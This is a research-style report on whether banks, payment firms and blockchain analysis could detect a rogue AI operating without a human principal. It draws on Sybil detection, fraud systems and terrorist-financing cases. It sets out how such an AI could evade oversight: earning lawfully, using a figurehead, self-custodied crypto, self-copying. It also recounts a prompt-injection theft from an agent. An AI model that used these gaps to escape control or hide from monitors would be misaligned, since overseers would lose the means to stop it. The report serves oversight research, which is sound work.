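One wallet in three in the sample was a Sybil, and about 75% of each Sybil's ten closest matches were also Sybils. If only one wallet in 100 were a Sybil, evidence of the same strength would mean that about 6% of the matches were Sybils. The study also reports that 92% of Sybils had at least one other Sybil among their ten closest matches, but ten wallets picked at random from this sample would include one about 98% of the time. The method became less accurate when the researchers matched later behaviour to earlier behaviour. It is best suited to finding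 more wallets like one already under suspicion, so it would be little help in finding a first rogue AI.

### Automation with a person behind it

The clearest evidence that these methods don't detect a missing principal comes from a giveaway by Linea, another network built on Ethereum. *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* (Polk) describes how the analytics firm Nansen examined 1,297,203 addresses whose owners had all passed a "proof of humanity" check. Nansen first flagged 654,443 of them. Because many honest people have several wallets, it then relaxed its rules and aimed mainly at automated groups of around 20 or more. It still removed 516,960 addresses, or 40% of the total, and Linea opened a website for disputes.

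If both the checks and the flags were right, hundreds of thousands of automated wallets had human owners. The ledger may show that a program sends the payments or that one owner controls 1,000 wallets, but it doesn't record whether the owner could stop the program. Sybil detection could also flag a lawful company that gave each of its 1,000 agents a wallet, and miss a rogue AI that used only one.

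Sybil detection would be more useful if an AI system copied itself and gave each copy its own wallet. The wallets might share a source of funds and behave alike, so analysts could link them without knowing what controlled them. But once the system had copied itself, there might be little time left to act.

Unlike bank records, public ledgers let anyone who knows the addresses of firms selling computing power add up how much a wallet earns and how much it pays those firms, without asking a bank and a cloud company to share data. This would work only for sellers that accept cryptocurrency, and the buyer could still be an ordinary start-up rather than an AI agent.

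### Wallets that declare an AI agent

Researchers who study AI agents' wallets mostly start with registered agents. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering agents, has linked registers for identity, reputation and validation, and identifies each agent by a unique token. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) combines entries from these registers with descriptions that developers store elsewhere. These descriptions could be retrieved and read for only some agents.

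Even a registered agent can be hard to match to a wallet. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) traced 746 identities to 605 wallets and collected the transactions those wallets sent between January and August 2026. When the register listed no separate wallet for an agent, the study used the wallet of the identity's owner, so people may have made some of the recorded transactions.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that storing a claim on a blockchain makes it permanent, but not necessarily accurate. It describes a stronger check, in which an AI model inspects an agent's code inside protected hardware and issues a score tied to that exact code, without revealing the code. This could show a customer which program they were dealing with, but it wouldn't show who could switch the program off.

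Analysts know much less about unregistered agents. The upper limit of Hodge's estimate of agents' share of x402 payments is about 12 times the lower limit. To improve the estimate, researchers would need examples of wallets known to be run by AI models and of wallets run by ordinary scripts. Test agents could supply the AI-run examples.

### How cryptocurrency could make an AI harder to stop

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that cryptocurrency allows kinds of harm that an AI system with a bank account could not cause, through what they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that no bank or government can normally block or reverse the AI's transactions. Anonymity means that investigators may be unable to connect a harmful wallet to a particular AI, or even to tell that an AI is using it.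 Automaticity comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A supplier can rely on the contract to pay, so they don't have to trust the AI or know that they are dealing with one.

Their example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Nobody can delete the contract, and it may go on taking victims' money after the agent is shut down. If the agent is still running, it can use the proceeds to offer strangers a bounty for a task through another contract, which pays automatically when the task is done.

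Real incidents so far support only part of this argument. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to send a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 after the attacker planted commands in its instructions. These cases show that cryptocurrency mistakes can be expensive and hard to undo, but neither agent escaped its owner's control.

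Critics can reply that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes with a new kind of perpetrator, and that public ledgers help investigators as well as criminals. Marino and Juels accept that such gaps in blockchain's protections would make the harms milder, but argue that agents differ from earlier perpetrators because they can operate on a large scale and may pursue goals nobody gave them. For early warning, the novelty of the harm matters less than how long an agent can operate without a firm that could stop it. Their case for autonomy is weaker here than their case for anonymity, because most agent payments use stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze.

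They recommend that exchanges and wallet companies monitor the accounts of known agents and look for signs of unknown ones. A platform could require biometric proof that a person had approved an unusual transaction. They warn that an agent might persuade someone to approve payments without checking them.

### Who could still intervene

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in August 2026, includes an open research question about who could stop what it calls "unstoppable autonomous agents", which run on infrastructure that nobody controls. It cites tests in which AI models could rent servers and write self-copying programs, but could not complete the whole process of copying themselves to outside machines. Identity checks were a particular obstacle, which suggests that even imperfect checks can delay self-copying.

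The survey also covers who would be legally responsible. US prosecutors who charged a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency, argued that maintaining the service amounted to running a regulated business. If no human directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear whom they would charge.

At present, several kinds of organisation can still interrupt an agent or its money.

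| Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Identify the customer and hold their money | Can act only when the money reaches the exchange |
| Company that keeps a wallet's keys | Refuse to make payments | Has no power over self-custodied wallets |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its own tokens, even in a self-custodied wallet | Has no power over ether, bitcoin or other issuers' tokens |
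| Emergency council of a blockchain network | Freeze funds on that network | Many networks have no such council |
| Model company or server host | Cut off the agent itself | Has to know which customer is the agent |

Stablecoin issuers are probably the most important of these for money in self-custodied wallets. Circle and Tether, which issue the dollar stablecoins USDC and USDT, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask, according to the survey. Circle could therefore freeze an agent's USDC even if no one else has the agent's keys. Marino and Juels note that money launderers still favour stablecoins, which suggests that freezes stop only some of them.

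Even a network that describes itself as decentralised may have people who can intervene. After a $292 million theft from the KelpDAO project, Arbitrum's Security Council froze over 30,000 ether linked to the attacker, according to *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit*, an article on the minor investment site Value the Markets. KelpDAO had also paused its smart contracts, which the analytics firm Chainalysis said helped prevent a possible second theft of $95 million.

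In that case, a victim could report an obvious crime, which justified the freeze. An AI that sold websites for stablecoins might leave all its customers satisfied, and an issuer that froze its money without a legal reason could expect a lawsuit. Freezing funds is therefore most useful after other evidence has identified the wallet.

Like the US rules, FATF's international standards place no duties on people who pay each other directly from self-custodied wallets. In decentralised finance, people trade and lend through smart contracts instead of through a company. Under FATF's 2021 guidance, countries should look for a person who has control or sufficient influence over such a service and regulate that person as a provider. If an AI ran the service and nobody controlled the AI, there might be no such person.

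Countries can still require exchanges to examine transfers from self-custodied wallets more closely. When such a wallet first sends money to an exchange, the exchange's staff can read the wallet's whole transaction history on the ledger before releasing the funds. A bank that receives an ordinary transfer can't look up the sender's account this way.

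## How well payment firms detect automated fraud

Payment firms usually can't look up a customer's whole history, but they have long experience of detecting unknown software. Criminals use bots to try stolen card numbers and open fake accounts by the million, and fraud teams have to recognise the bots from payments and sign-ups alone. Of the searches done at this scale, this is the most similar to a search for AI-controlled accounts, but it is easier because the bots repeat the same harmful actions.

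### Card testing

A criminal who buys a list of stolen cards doesn't know which ones still work. In card testing, the criminal uses a script to check each card by making a tiny payment with it or saving it on a shop's website. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* also calls this "enumeration", the term Visa uses.

At the peak of a wave of attacks in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Its engineers limited how many requests its systems would process in a short period. They also cut the time to launch an updated detection model from a day or two to under an hour. Card networks don't tell Stripe which payments are tests, so the engineers had to develop their own way of labelling them before they could train a model on individual payments.

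In May 2025, Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions, which it said had raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with the company's head of data and AI, gives the underlying figures as a rise from 59% to 97%. The model examines each payment alongside recent activity by the same buyer, card, device and merchant. A $1 payment looks ordinary by itself but suspicious if the same device has just tried 40 other cards.

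Stripe sells this detector, and its announcement includes no false-positive rate. The 97% also depends on what Stripe counts as an attack. An attack that nobody recognised would not appear in the figures as either caught or missed. The improvement is probably real, since Stripe presumably judged both models by the same standard, but the 97% is best read as the share of recognised attacks that the detector caught.

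Visa (2024), by contrast, said its new score for enumeration attacks had cut false positives by 85% compared with other risk models, but didn't say how many attacks the score caught. Visa sells the product, and the 85% figure comes from its own documentation. Even a cut this large would only lower the 1% false-positive rate in the earlier example to 0.15%, far above the 0.008% needed for one flag in ten to be correct.

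### Results from 2026

Many of the newer results concern people who repeatedly open new accounts to use AI services without paying. In *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, Stripe employees Lin and Wang report that Stripe's software blocked more than 550,000 risky free trials at four AI companies in two months. They estimate that this saved $4.4 million in computing costs, or $8 a trial.

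Lin and Wang put the software's accuracy at 90%, but software that approved every trial could also have high accuracy. Bakouch, another Stripe employee, writes in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies are linked to one person opening several accounts. If one trial in six were abusive, approving every trial would be right 83% of the time.

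Stripe makes a more informative claim on a product page, that it blocks fraudulent trials with 95% precision. With one trial in six abusive, a flag at that precision raises the odds of abuse from 1:5 to 19:1, a factor of 95. That is close to the factor of 90 in the earlier example, where precision was only 0.09% because rogue accounts were so rare. Stripe's precision is therefore high largely because trial abuse is common.

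Chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and their bank takes the money back from the merchant, provide evidence that a vendor can't define for itself. The gift-card exchange Raise cut its chargeback rate from 0.53% to 0.29% with models from the fraud-detection company Sardine, according to PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026). The share of orders that staff had to review fell from as much as 18% to 0.25%. This is one customer's experience, and a merchant can also reduce chargebacks by refusing more honest orders. But it suggests that better software can save a lot of staff time where fraud is fairly common.

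### Two account farms

An account farm creates fake accounts in bulk, usually to sell. Two of the largest known farms operated openly for a long time, even though the companies whose services they abused had software to detect fake accounts.

Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes how the company found Storm-1152, its name for a group based in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft had tracked a rise in such accounts since 2022 and used machine learning to detect them. In February 2023 Matthew Mesa, a Microsoft researcher, noticed more and more Outlook accounts in mass phishing campaigns and wondered whether they were related. The next month, fake accounts signing up for free trials caused outages at a large Microsoft customer, which then blocked all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses. Other partners and suppliers also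 complained.

Investigators then made undercover test purchases from the group, which Microsoft says sold its services on ordinary public websites. Payment identifiers and social media pages helped them identify three people behind the group, but phishing emails and complaints had first led them to it. On 7 December 2023, about ten months after Mesa's observation, Microsoft obtained a court order to seize the websites.

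Sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately after the seizure. Microsoft's algorithms and partners later identified close to the same share of sign-ups as abusive, so their estimate was probably about right. Detectors can rarely be checked this way, but the figures are Microsoft's own. The group later returned with a new website, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit the following July.

The second farm sold access to phone numbers, which customers used to pass websites' sign-up checks. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards in an operation called SIMCARTEL. The numbers came from more than 80 countries and worked with over 160 online services, according to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*. CyberScoop's *Europol dismantles cybercrime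 network linked to $5.8M in financial losses* reports that Europol has traced more than 49 million accounts to the farm.

The police haven't said how long the farm ran. The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying "we thought for a long time about how to fight it", which suggests that the police knew about the farm well before the raids. ComplexDiscovery's *When Anonymity Becomes a Weapon* traces the case to unusual call patterns reported by telecoms companies in three countries, but neither the Latvian police nor Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) confirms this.

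The Latvian farm is a useful precedent for the figurehead company. Police say the suspects ran it under cover of a legitimate business, with public websites and paying customers. The suspects evidently had access to banks, because police seized €431,000 from bank accounts. Neither the police nor Eurojust credits a bank with raising the alarm. A bank may have filed a report that remains secret, but the public record suggests that the harm done by the farm's customers led investigators to it. Even that harm left few traces for a farm of this size. Investigators knew of about 3,200 victims, or roughly one for every 15,000 online accounts.

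### Why automated fraud can be detected

Four conditions help payment firms catch bots. An AI earning money by fraud would meet most of them, but one earning it lawfully would meet almost none.

| Condition | Card testing | AI that earns by fraud | AI that earns lawfully and saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many repeated attempts | Thousands or millions of similar payments | Yes for small scams, no for one large theft | Ordinary sales only |
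| Quick feedback | Declined cards at once, disputes later | Disputes and failed payments | None |
| Victims who report | Cardholders and merchants | Whoever it robs | None |
| A right to block at once | Yes | Yes, for payments that look fraudulent | Hard to justify without a crime or broken contract |

Repetition gives a detector many chances. If each attempt has a probability q of exposing a bot, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts exposes it is:

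1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each transaction has a 1% chance of exposing the operator, a script that tests 1,000 cards is almost certain to be exposed, but a company that receives one client payment a month has only an 11% chance of being exposed in a year. These figures assume that transactions are independent, which real ones aren't. Even so, a card tester has to make many attempts because most of the value lies in finding the few good cards, while an AI that sells websites doesn't need many transactions.

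Payment firms can learn which of their fraud predictions were right. According to Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, the company's models predict whether a payment will lead to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning from the card network, both of which Stripe can later check. These events can happen quickly. Visa found that 33% of accounts exposed by enumeration suffered fraud within five days. Staff can label the new cases and retrain the model before criminals have changed their methods much. But when a lawfully run AI company delivers what it sold, no later event shows the bank that it missed something.

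Victims detect much of the fraud for free. The large customer that blocked Outlook sign-ups could complain without knowing who ran Storm-1152 or whether a person or a program had created the accounts. By contrast, customers of an AI-run company would complain only if they were unhappy with their websites. The figurehead would be the person most likely to know that nobody was in control, but might lose an income by reporting it.

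Card issuers can tolerate some mistaken refusals because the customer can usually try again or use another card. Visa's score takes 20 milliseconds, so an issuer can use it to refuse a payment before any money moves. Firms can also match their response to the strength of the evidence. Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* recommends extra checks for an account with one weak link to known abusers and a block for an account with several strong ones. A bank needs much better evidence before closing a company's only account, because that would do far more damage than declining a card.

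One of Stripe's new products monitors customers who buy computing power or other services on credit, and predicts as their use builds up which of them won't pay. Bakouch explains that a business can then demand money in advance or cut the customer off before the bill is due. This is very close to the monitoring of computing purchases that an early-warning system would need, and it works while the customer is still using the service. But Stripe built it to predict one kind of harm, unpaid bills, so an AI that paid on time would look like a good customer.

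Payment firms have a much better chance of detecting an AI that earns money by fraud. Blocking a payment protects the victim but doesn't stop the AI, which could try again elsewhere, as Storm-1152 did.

Account-farm investigations suggest that confirming one account controlled by a rogue AI would help payment firms find others. Stripe advises firms that confirm one abusive account to search their records for connected accounts. With a confirmed rogue AI account, payment firms could search for shared devices, cards and trading partners, and retrain their models on what they found. Stripe was able to launch updated models within an hour in 2022, so updating the software need not cause a long delay, but finding and confirming the first case probably would.

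### Lawful shopping agents and false declines

Until recently, a shop could often treat automation as a reason to refuse an order. Now that bots can shop for real customers, that rule can lose the shop sales through false declines, which are refusals of honest payments.

Early in 2025, the usual complaint was that agents couldn't get through systems designed for people. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino pointed out that even developers who wanted direct software access to a service first had to fill in web forms, verify their identity and pay through steps meant for human cardholders. By 2026, fraud-prevention companies were more worried about telling good agents from bad ones. In ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, Frank Teruel warns that firms that block all automation risk blocking legitimate users, and says that lawful and malicious agents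 have identical technical characteristics. Teruel is an executive at Arkose Labs, which helped Microsoft investigate Storm-1152. The company sells bot detection, so he has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. His claim is still plausible, because honest buyers and thieves can use the same browsing software.

In 2026 Stripe began scoring payments on its checkout pages by how likely they were to come from a malicious bot, and let merchants decide how to use the score. A shop might refuse automated orders for limited-edition shoes but accept them for printer paper. When an agent pays with one of Stripe's special payment tokens, the token includes warnings about stolen cards and card testing, according to Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage*.

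Banks seem to be further behind. In *Agentic fraud creeps into holidays*, Marek (2026) reports that many financial institutions that use BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that Visa finished acquiring on 1 December, weren't ready for shopping agents as the 2026 holiday season began. According to PYMNTS's *Nearly 9 in 10 Card Issuers Turn to AI to Stop Fraud* (2026), 89% of card issuers plan to adopt or expand AI against fraud, but the survey didn't measure results.

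No payment firm appears to have published the share of lawful agents' payments that it declines, so it is unclear whether that share fell between 2025 and 2026. Even a tiny rate of false declines could cause trouble for agents that pay often. If a firm wrongly declined one payment in 10,000, an agent making 10,000 small payments would have a 63% chance of at least one false decline. Firms will probably respond by relaxing their limits on how often a customer can pay, which would remove one of the few existing rules that an unusually active rogue AI might break.

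The new bot scores won't replace that rule, because they are meant to detect abuse such as bulk-buying scarce goods or reusing promotional offers. An AI that rented servers at full price would have no reason to do either.

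## How terrorist financing was actually uncovered

A terrorist who lives on wages and pays full price looks like a good customer to a bank, as would an AI that earns its money lawfully. Banks have been looking for such terrorists since 2001, so terrorist financing is a better test than card fraud of whether they could detect such an AI. The public record suggests that banks rarely, if ever, identify terrorists before anyone else does, but their records become very useful once someone else has supplied a name.

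### The 9/11 hijackers' accounts

The best-documented case is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the US government's inquiry into the attacks, had access to the 19 hijackers' bank statements and transfer records and to the FBI's analysis of them. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, part of a 2004 staff study, reports that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through US accounts over nearly two years.

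The hijackers opened the accounts in their own names. They received about $130,000 in transfers from abroad and carried in more money as cash and traveller's cheques. Some also used cards to draw on foreign accounts. Typically, a large deposit was followed by many small withdrawals and card payments, which is normal for a foreign student. No bank filed a SAR about any of the hijackers before the attacks, and the commission's staff judged that, even with hindsight, none should have.

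One of two incidents that might have raised an alarm came in September 2000, when a helper in Dubai sent $70,000 in a single transfer. The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* reports that the plot's organiser, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, was angry because he thought the amount would alert the security services. But the helper, who worked for a computer wholesaler, knew that Dubai computer firms often sent that much, and nobody questioned the transfer.

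In the other incident, in June 2001, one of the hijackers tried to cash a cheque for $2,180 at a Florida branch of SunTrust Bank. His identity documents showed different addresses and the signature didn't seem to match the one on file, so the manager refused the cheque and warned other branches to watch the account for fraud. SunTrust didn't report him to the government because it had no evidence of a crime. Even if the bank had filed a report, it would have been about a doubtful signature on a small cheque.

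After the attacks, the FBI looked for features that the hijackers' accounts shared. The men had come to banks in groups, described themselves as students, spent heavily on flight schools and air fares, and received transfers from the United Arab Emirates. The commission's staff thought this profile might catch an exact repeat of the plot but not a different one. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of the largest banks, spent two years working with government investigators on a general profile of terrorist operatives and concluded that it couldn't be done.

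Banks have much better software now, so a new attempt might do better. But the consortium had the government's help and confirmed cases to study, which a bank looking for rogue AI activity would lack.

### What the same records could have done

By August 2001, the US government had reason to believe that two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks, and they used them until the day before the attacks. The commission's staff worked out how investigators could have used the records:

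1. A search for the two names would have found their banks.
2. Their debit-card payments for hotel rooms would have shown the FBI where to look for them.
3. A card payment on 27 August would have led to al Hazmi's brother, because al Hazmi bought tickets for both of them on American Airlines Flight 77, which they later hijacked.
4. Account-opening forms would have led to two more men, Hani Hanjour and Majed Moqed. Each had opened an account at the same bank and time as al Hazmi, and given the same address.

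These steps would have identified all five Flight 77 hijackers. The staff claim only that this might have prevented the attacks. In 2001 the search would probably have failed at the first step, because the FBI had no practical way to ask thousands of banks about a name. Even an experienced agent would have been unlikely to try, and banks usually took a long time to answer a subpoena.

The FBI has since compiled a list of contacts at financial firms whom its agents can reach at any hour. Investigators can now use section 314(a) requests to search many banks at once. In one terrorism case, agents found two accounts by ordinary methods and 19 more through a 314(a) request. The founder of the FBI's terrorist-financing section told the commission's staff that the bureau would now find al Mihdhar "in a heartbeat". He was praising a system he had built, but the staff also reported that rapid tracing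 had helped locate terrorists in another country and prevent attacks there on several occasions.

The quality of the banks' records limits how well tracing works. In 2004, one mid-sized bank had to email 28 people to answer a single 314(a) request. An official at another institution counted 85 people in New York City alone who shared the name of the plot's leader, Mohamed Atta.

### How US plots came to light

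The 9/11 plot might have been unusual, so a larger sample is useful. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against US targets between 1999 and 2009. Eighteen ended in an attack or an attempted one, and the authorities foiled the other 68. For each foiled plot, it also recorded who supplied the first clue.

| Source of the first clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
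| Federal law enforcement | 20 |
| Members of the public | 20 |
| State or local police | 15 |
| Intelligence agencies | 13 |

The first clue was usually something a person said or did in front of someone else. In 29 cases it was a report of a specific plot, including 12 tips from the public and 12 cases in which a plotter asked an undercover agent or informant for help. Investigations of other crimes exposed 12 more plots, half of them unexpectedly, while police were looking into matters such as a parole violation or a traffic offence. Linking a case to other investigations or intelligence records, often called "connecting the dots", triggered a full investigation in only three cases.

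Strom and colleagues use "suspicious activity reports" to mean tips, emergency calls and police notes about odd behaviour, not reports from banks. None of their 14 types of first clue is a bank report. A bank report could still have played a part in a case they classified another way, such as a counterfeiting investigation. They relied on public sources, which they warn probably understate the work of intelligence agencies. Bank reports are also secret, so public sources could miss their contribution too.

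The study also covers only plots to cause casualties or destroy critical infrastructure. It leaves out most fund-raising for groups abroad, where bank data might help more.

Strom and colleagues found that stockpiles of weapons or bomb materials never provided the first clue to a plot, even though most attacks require them. But stockpiles were among the most common evidence that investigators found once they had a reason to search. The researchers couldn't explain why reports of stockpiling had never exposed a plot. Renting AI chips could similarly attract little attention at first but become strong evidence once an investigator has a suspect.

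A first clue also has to reach someone who acts on it. Clues preceded seven of the 18 attacks, and in four of those cases the authorities apparently failed to pursue them fully. For example, the father of the man who tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 had told US officials about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen.

### Small plots in Europe

European plots have become cheaper and more local since 2001, which makes them harder for banks to detect. *Lone-Actor and Small Cell Terrorist Attacks*, a 2017 study by the British defence think tank RUSI, examined 63 plots in Britain and France. It found that the plotters often paid for everything themselves, and that their finances were often indistinguishable from ordinary people's.

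Reimer and Redhead's *A New Normal* (2021) extends this work to 106 European cases from 2015 to 2020 and draws on interviews with officials, bank staff and researchers. It also summarises Emilie Oftedal's 2015 study of 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Europe between 1994 and 2013. In her study, about 80% of the attacks by small, independent groups cost less than $10,000. The money came mostly from wages, savings, loans and state benefits.

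Reimer and Redhead nevertheless argue that cheap attacks can leave a financial trace. Knives were the main weapon in 40% of their cases, and an attacker may already own one. Bombs, used in 20%, need parts and somewhere to assemble them, so the more ambitious plots left more evidence. Some attackers' finances also changed shortly before they acted. The man who drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016 made four cash withdrawals of about €2,000 each and was overdrawn a few days before the attack. One of the men behind the Paris attacks of January 2015 had applied for several loans in a short time and obtained €6,000 with false documents.

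These describe many people who are short of money, even if they look like warning signs in hindsight. Reimer and Redhead's cases were all terrorist plots, so they can't show how often innocent customers behave the same way. Banks usually can't tell what a customer bought from a large online shop, and the same is true of payments to cloud companies.

The officials Reimer and Redhead interviewed had little faith in bank reports as a source of leads. A former senior British police officer said he had "never" seen one lead to a terrorist-financing investigation, and Swedish and Dutch officials expressed similar views. A Swedish official described the system's limited ability to help before an attack as "a feature, not a bug". Reports can take weeks or months to produce, and usually only 1% to 2% lead to a criminal investigation of any kind.

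### Looking for cases that began with a bank

None of these studies identifies a terrorist plot that was first discovered through a bank's report. The two closest examples are efforts that began with banks or their reports, but neither is known to have uncovered a plot.

The first dates from January 2002, when FinCEN published an analysis of SARs that banks had already filed. It described five cases that might have involved terrorist fund-raising, and in these the bank reports did come first. But the 9/11 Commission's staff found that the cases mainly showed signs of ordinary money laundering, by people whom FinCEN described as "nationals of countries associated with terrorist activity". The staff thought the analysis would be little use against a capable fund-raising group, whose accounts would probably look like those of a legitimate Islamic charity.

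Several large European banks later began searching their own customer data for possible terrorists, including people travelling to fight in the Middle East. Banks in Britain, France and Germany ran similar searches for small, independent plots. According to Reimer and Redhead, many bank staff thought the new methods had potential, but no public evidence shows whether the searches for small plots worked. The authorities often did not use the banks' findings, partly because the banks described customers as risky without meeting the legal standard of suspicion.

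Some successes may have stayed secret. Police may not want to reveal that a bank report started an investigation, and a plot they stop early may never come to trial. But the officials who told Reimer and Redhead that such reports had produced few leads would have known about some of the secret cases. Banks may sometimes have been the first to flag a case, but probably not often.

### The case for following the money

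Defenders of these efforts reply that bank reports are the wrong way to judge them. Bauer and Levitt write in *Funding in Place* (2020) that the work includes financial sanctions, common international standards and cooperation between governments, and does not consist mainly of tracking bank accounts and investigating suspicious reports. They say its purpose was to disrupt terrorist networks, not to defeat terrorism by itself.

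The best evidence offered by supporters of sanctions and asset freezes is the fall in al-Qaeda's budget, from about $30 million a year before the 2001 attacks to less than $1 million by 2010. These measures probably contributed, but the United States and its allies were also killing and capturing the group's leaders, so it is hard to say how much. A smaller budget also doesn't rule out an attack. The 9/11 plot cost less than 2% of al-Qaeda's annual budget at the time, and a much poorer group could still have paid for most European attacks.

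Monitoring may also deter terrorists from using banks. Bauer and Levitt (2022), in *Terror Financing Typologies and the Means of Combating Them*, describe how al-Qaeda turned to couriers and informal money-transfer networks after the UN imposed sanctions in 1999. The 9/11 Commission's staff argue that this kind of pressure makes fund-raising slower and riskier, but accept that nobody can measure the benefit. A rogue AI might also find it harder to grow if banks and cloud companies checked customers carefully, even if those checks never identified it. But if the AI moved its money elsewhere, banks could no longer see that money.

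Financial records also help investigators map networks. Roth, Greenburg and Wille wrote in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, the overview of the commission's staff study, that completely cutting off al-Qaeda's money had proved "essentially impossible", but tracking it had been a very effective way to find operatives and disrupt plots. So the US government came to focus more on following the money than on stopping it.

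The largest known tool for this is the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. Through it, the US Treasury began searching the records of SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, after the 2001 attacks. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and the United States and the EU later negotiated an agreement on its use. Under that agreement, analysts may trace a person's past payments only if they already have evidence linking that person to terrorism, and may not mine the data for suspicious patterns to flag new suspects.

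Public appeals for money can also give investigators a starting point. Bauer and Levitt describe how the armed wing of Hamas asked for bitcoin donations online and told donors that nobody could trace them. Starting from these appeals, US agents followed the money on the blockchain and seized 150 cryptocurrency accounts. They then took over the group's websites and ran them secretly, so that new donations went to wallets the government controlled.

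France has gone further than tracing. Since 2015 its FIU, Tracfin, has directly monitored the finances of people in an interior ministry database of known and suspected terrorists and criminals. This could give warning of an attack, but only if the attacker is already in the database. RUSI recommended something similar in 2017, proposing that security agencies identify suspects by other means and FIUs help banks watch them more closely.

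Closer cooperation also seems to improve what banks report. A Dutch partnership between banks and the authorities produced 300 reports on specific cases in the two years to June 2019. On average, each contained 6.4 times as much usable intelligence as an ordinary report on terrorist financing. A senior Dutch official also told Reimer and Redhead that, after a shooting on a Utrecht tram in March 2019, financial information had helped find the suspect.

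Many countries struggle even with known cases. In July 2025, FATF reported that 69% of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural weaknesses in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing.

### How much money each would need

Terrorist cells are hard to detect partly because they need little money, whereas an AI system that pays for its own computing power could need far more. The table compares three possible sizes of AI operation with terrorist cases. It uses the $10 a day that the Polish developer's agent cost to run, and assumes that an advanced AI chip rents for $2 an hour.

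| AI operation | Cost of computing per year | Terrorist case of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on an ordinary server | $3,650 | Most of the small European attacks in Oftedal's study, at under $10,000 each |
| One server with eight AI chips | About $140,000 | The 9/11 hijackers, with about $300,000 in US accounts over nearly two years |
| 100 AI chips | About $1.75 million | Global Relief Foundation, a charity that sent $3.7 million abroad in 2000 |

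An AI able to do serious damage would probably be nearer the bottom of the table, so fund-raising networks are a closer parallel than cells. Like those networks, it would need a steady income and would keep making large payments to the same kinds of recipient.

The fund-raising networks didn't stand out to banks either. Global Relief Foundation and Benevolence International Foundation were both based in Illinois, and Benevolence received more than $15 million in donations between 1995 and 2000. The US government named both as supporters of terrorism in 2002, although the 9/11 Commission's staff considered it an open question whether Benevolence had funded al-Qaeda. To a bank, each would have looked like a charity sending money to places in need, which was at least partly true. An AI-run company could similarly pass for a start-up.

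Before 2001, FBI agents in several field offices had gathered significant intelligence on suspected terrorist fund-raisers, according to Roth and colleagues. But the agents had no plan for using it and little hope of bringing criminal cases, partly because foreign governments didn't cooperate enough and partly because the agents believed the rules kept them from sharing intelligence with prosecutors. Better detection alone wouldn't have solved these problems.

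### Other differences between terrorists and AI systems

Investigators could have traced the 9/11 hijackers because the hijackers used their real names. An AI system has no legal name, so investigators would need to search for something else, such as a figurehead, a device, a wallet address or an account with a company that sells access to AI models. Any one of these might lead to only one copy of the system, but the system's regular payments for computing power could give investigators a trail to follow after they found the first account.

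Investigators can also use 314(a) requests against terrorists who live on wages, but probably not against an AI-run company with lawful income.

The commission's staff warned that banks with no reliable signs of terrorism to look for might rely mainly on customers' religion or nationality. That would be unfair, and it would work badly because almost all the customers affected would be innocent. Some Islamic charities lost their accounts because of this kind of caution. Banks with no reliable way to tell whether an AI has a principal could make a similar mistake by treating automation itself as suspicious.

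### Where the first lead about an AI might come from

Terrorism investigators got their first leads from suspects' relatives and former associates, informants, and intercepted messages. Most of these sources have some equivalent for AI, but the equivalents work best when an AI has escaped from a known developer or needs help from people.

The developer, or the company running the servers, is probably the best source of leads. Network monitoring or internal logs, not payment monitoring, exposed the incidents at AISI, Alibaba and OpenAI. If a developer discovered that a copy of its model was running elsewhere, the developer's logs might contain email addresses, account names or wallet addresses that the model had used. Banks and blockchain analysts could start tracing from those.

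People who deal with the AI could also report it, just as members of the public reported 20 of the foiled US plots. A supplier might notice that nobody at a company ever joins a call, or a frightened figurehead might go to the police. These tips are less likely than tips about terrorism because the people involved may not see any harm.

Undercover work might also help. An AI that needed a person to open an account or sign a lease could unknowingly ask an investigator, just as the 12 US plotters unknowingly asked undercover agents or informants for help. No police force appears to have tried this with AI systems, and many would need evidence of a crime before they could.

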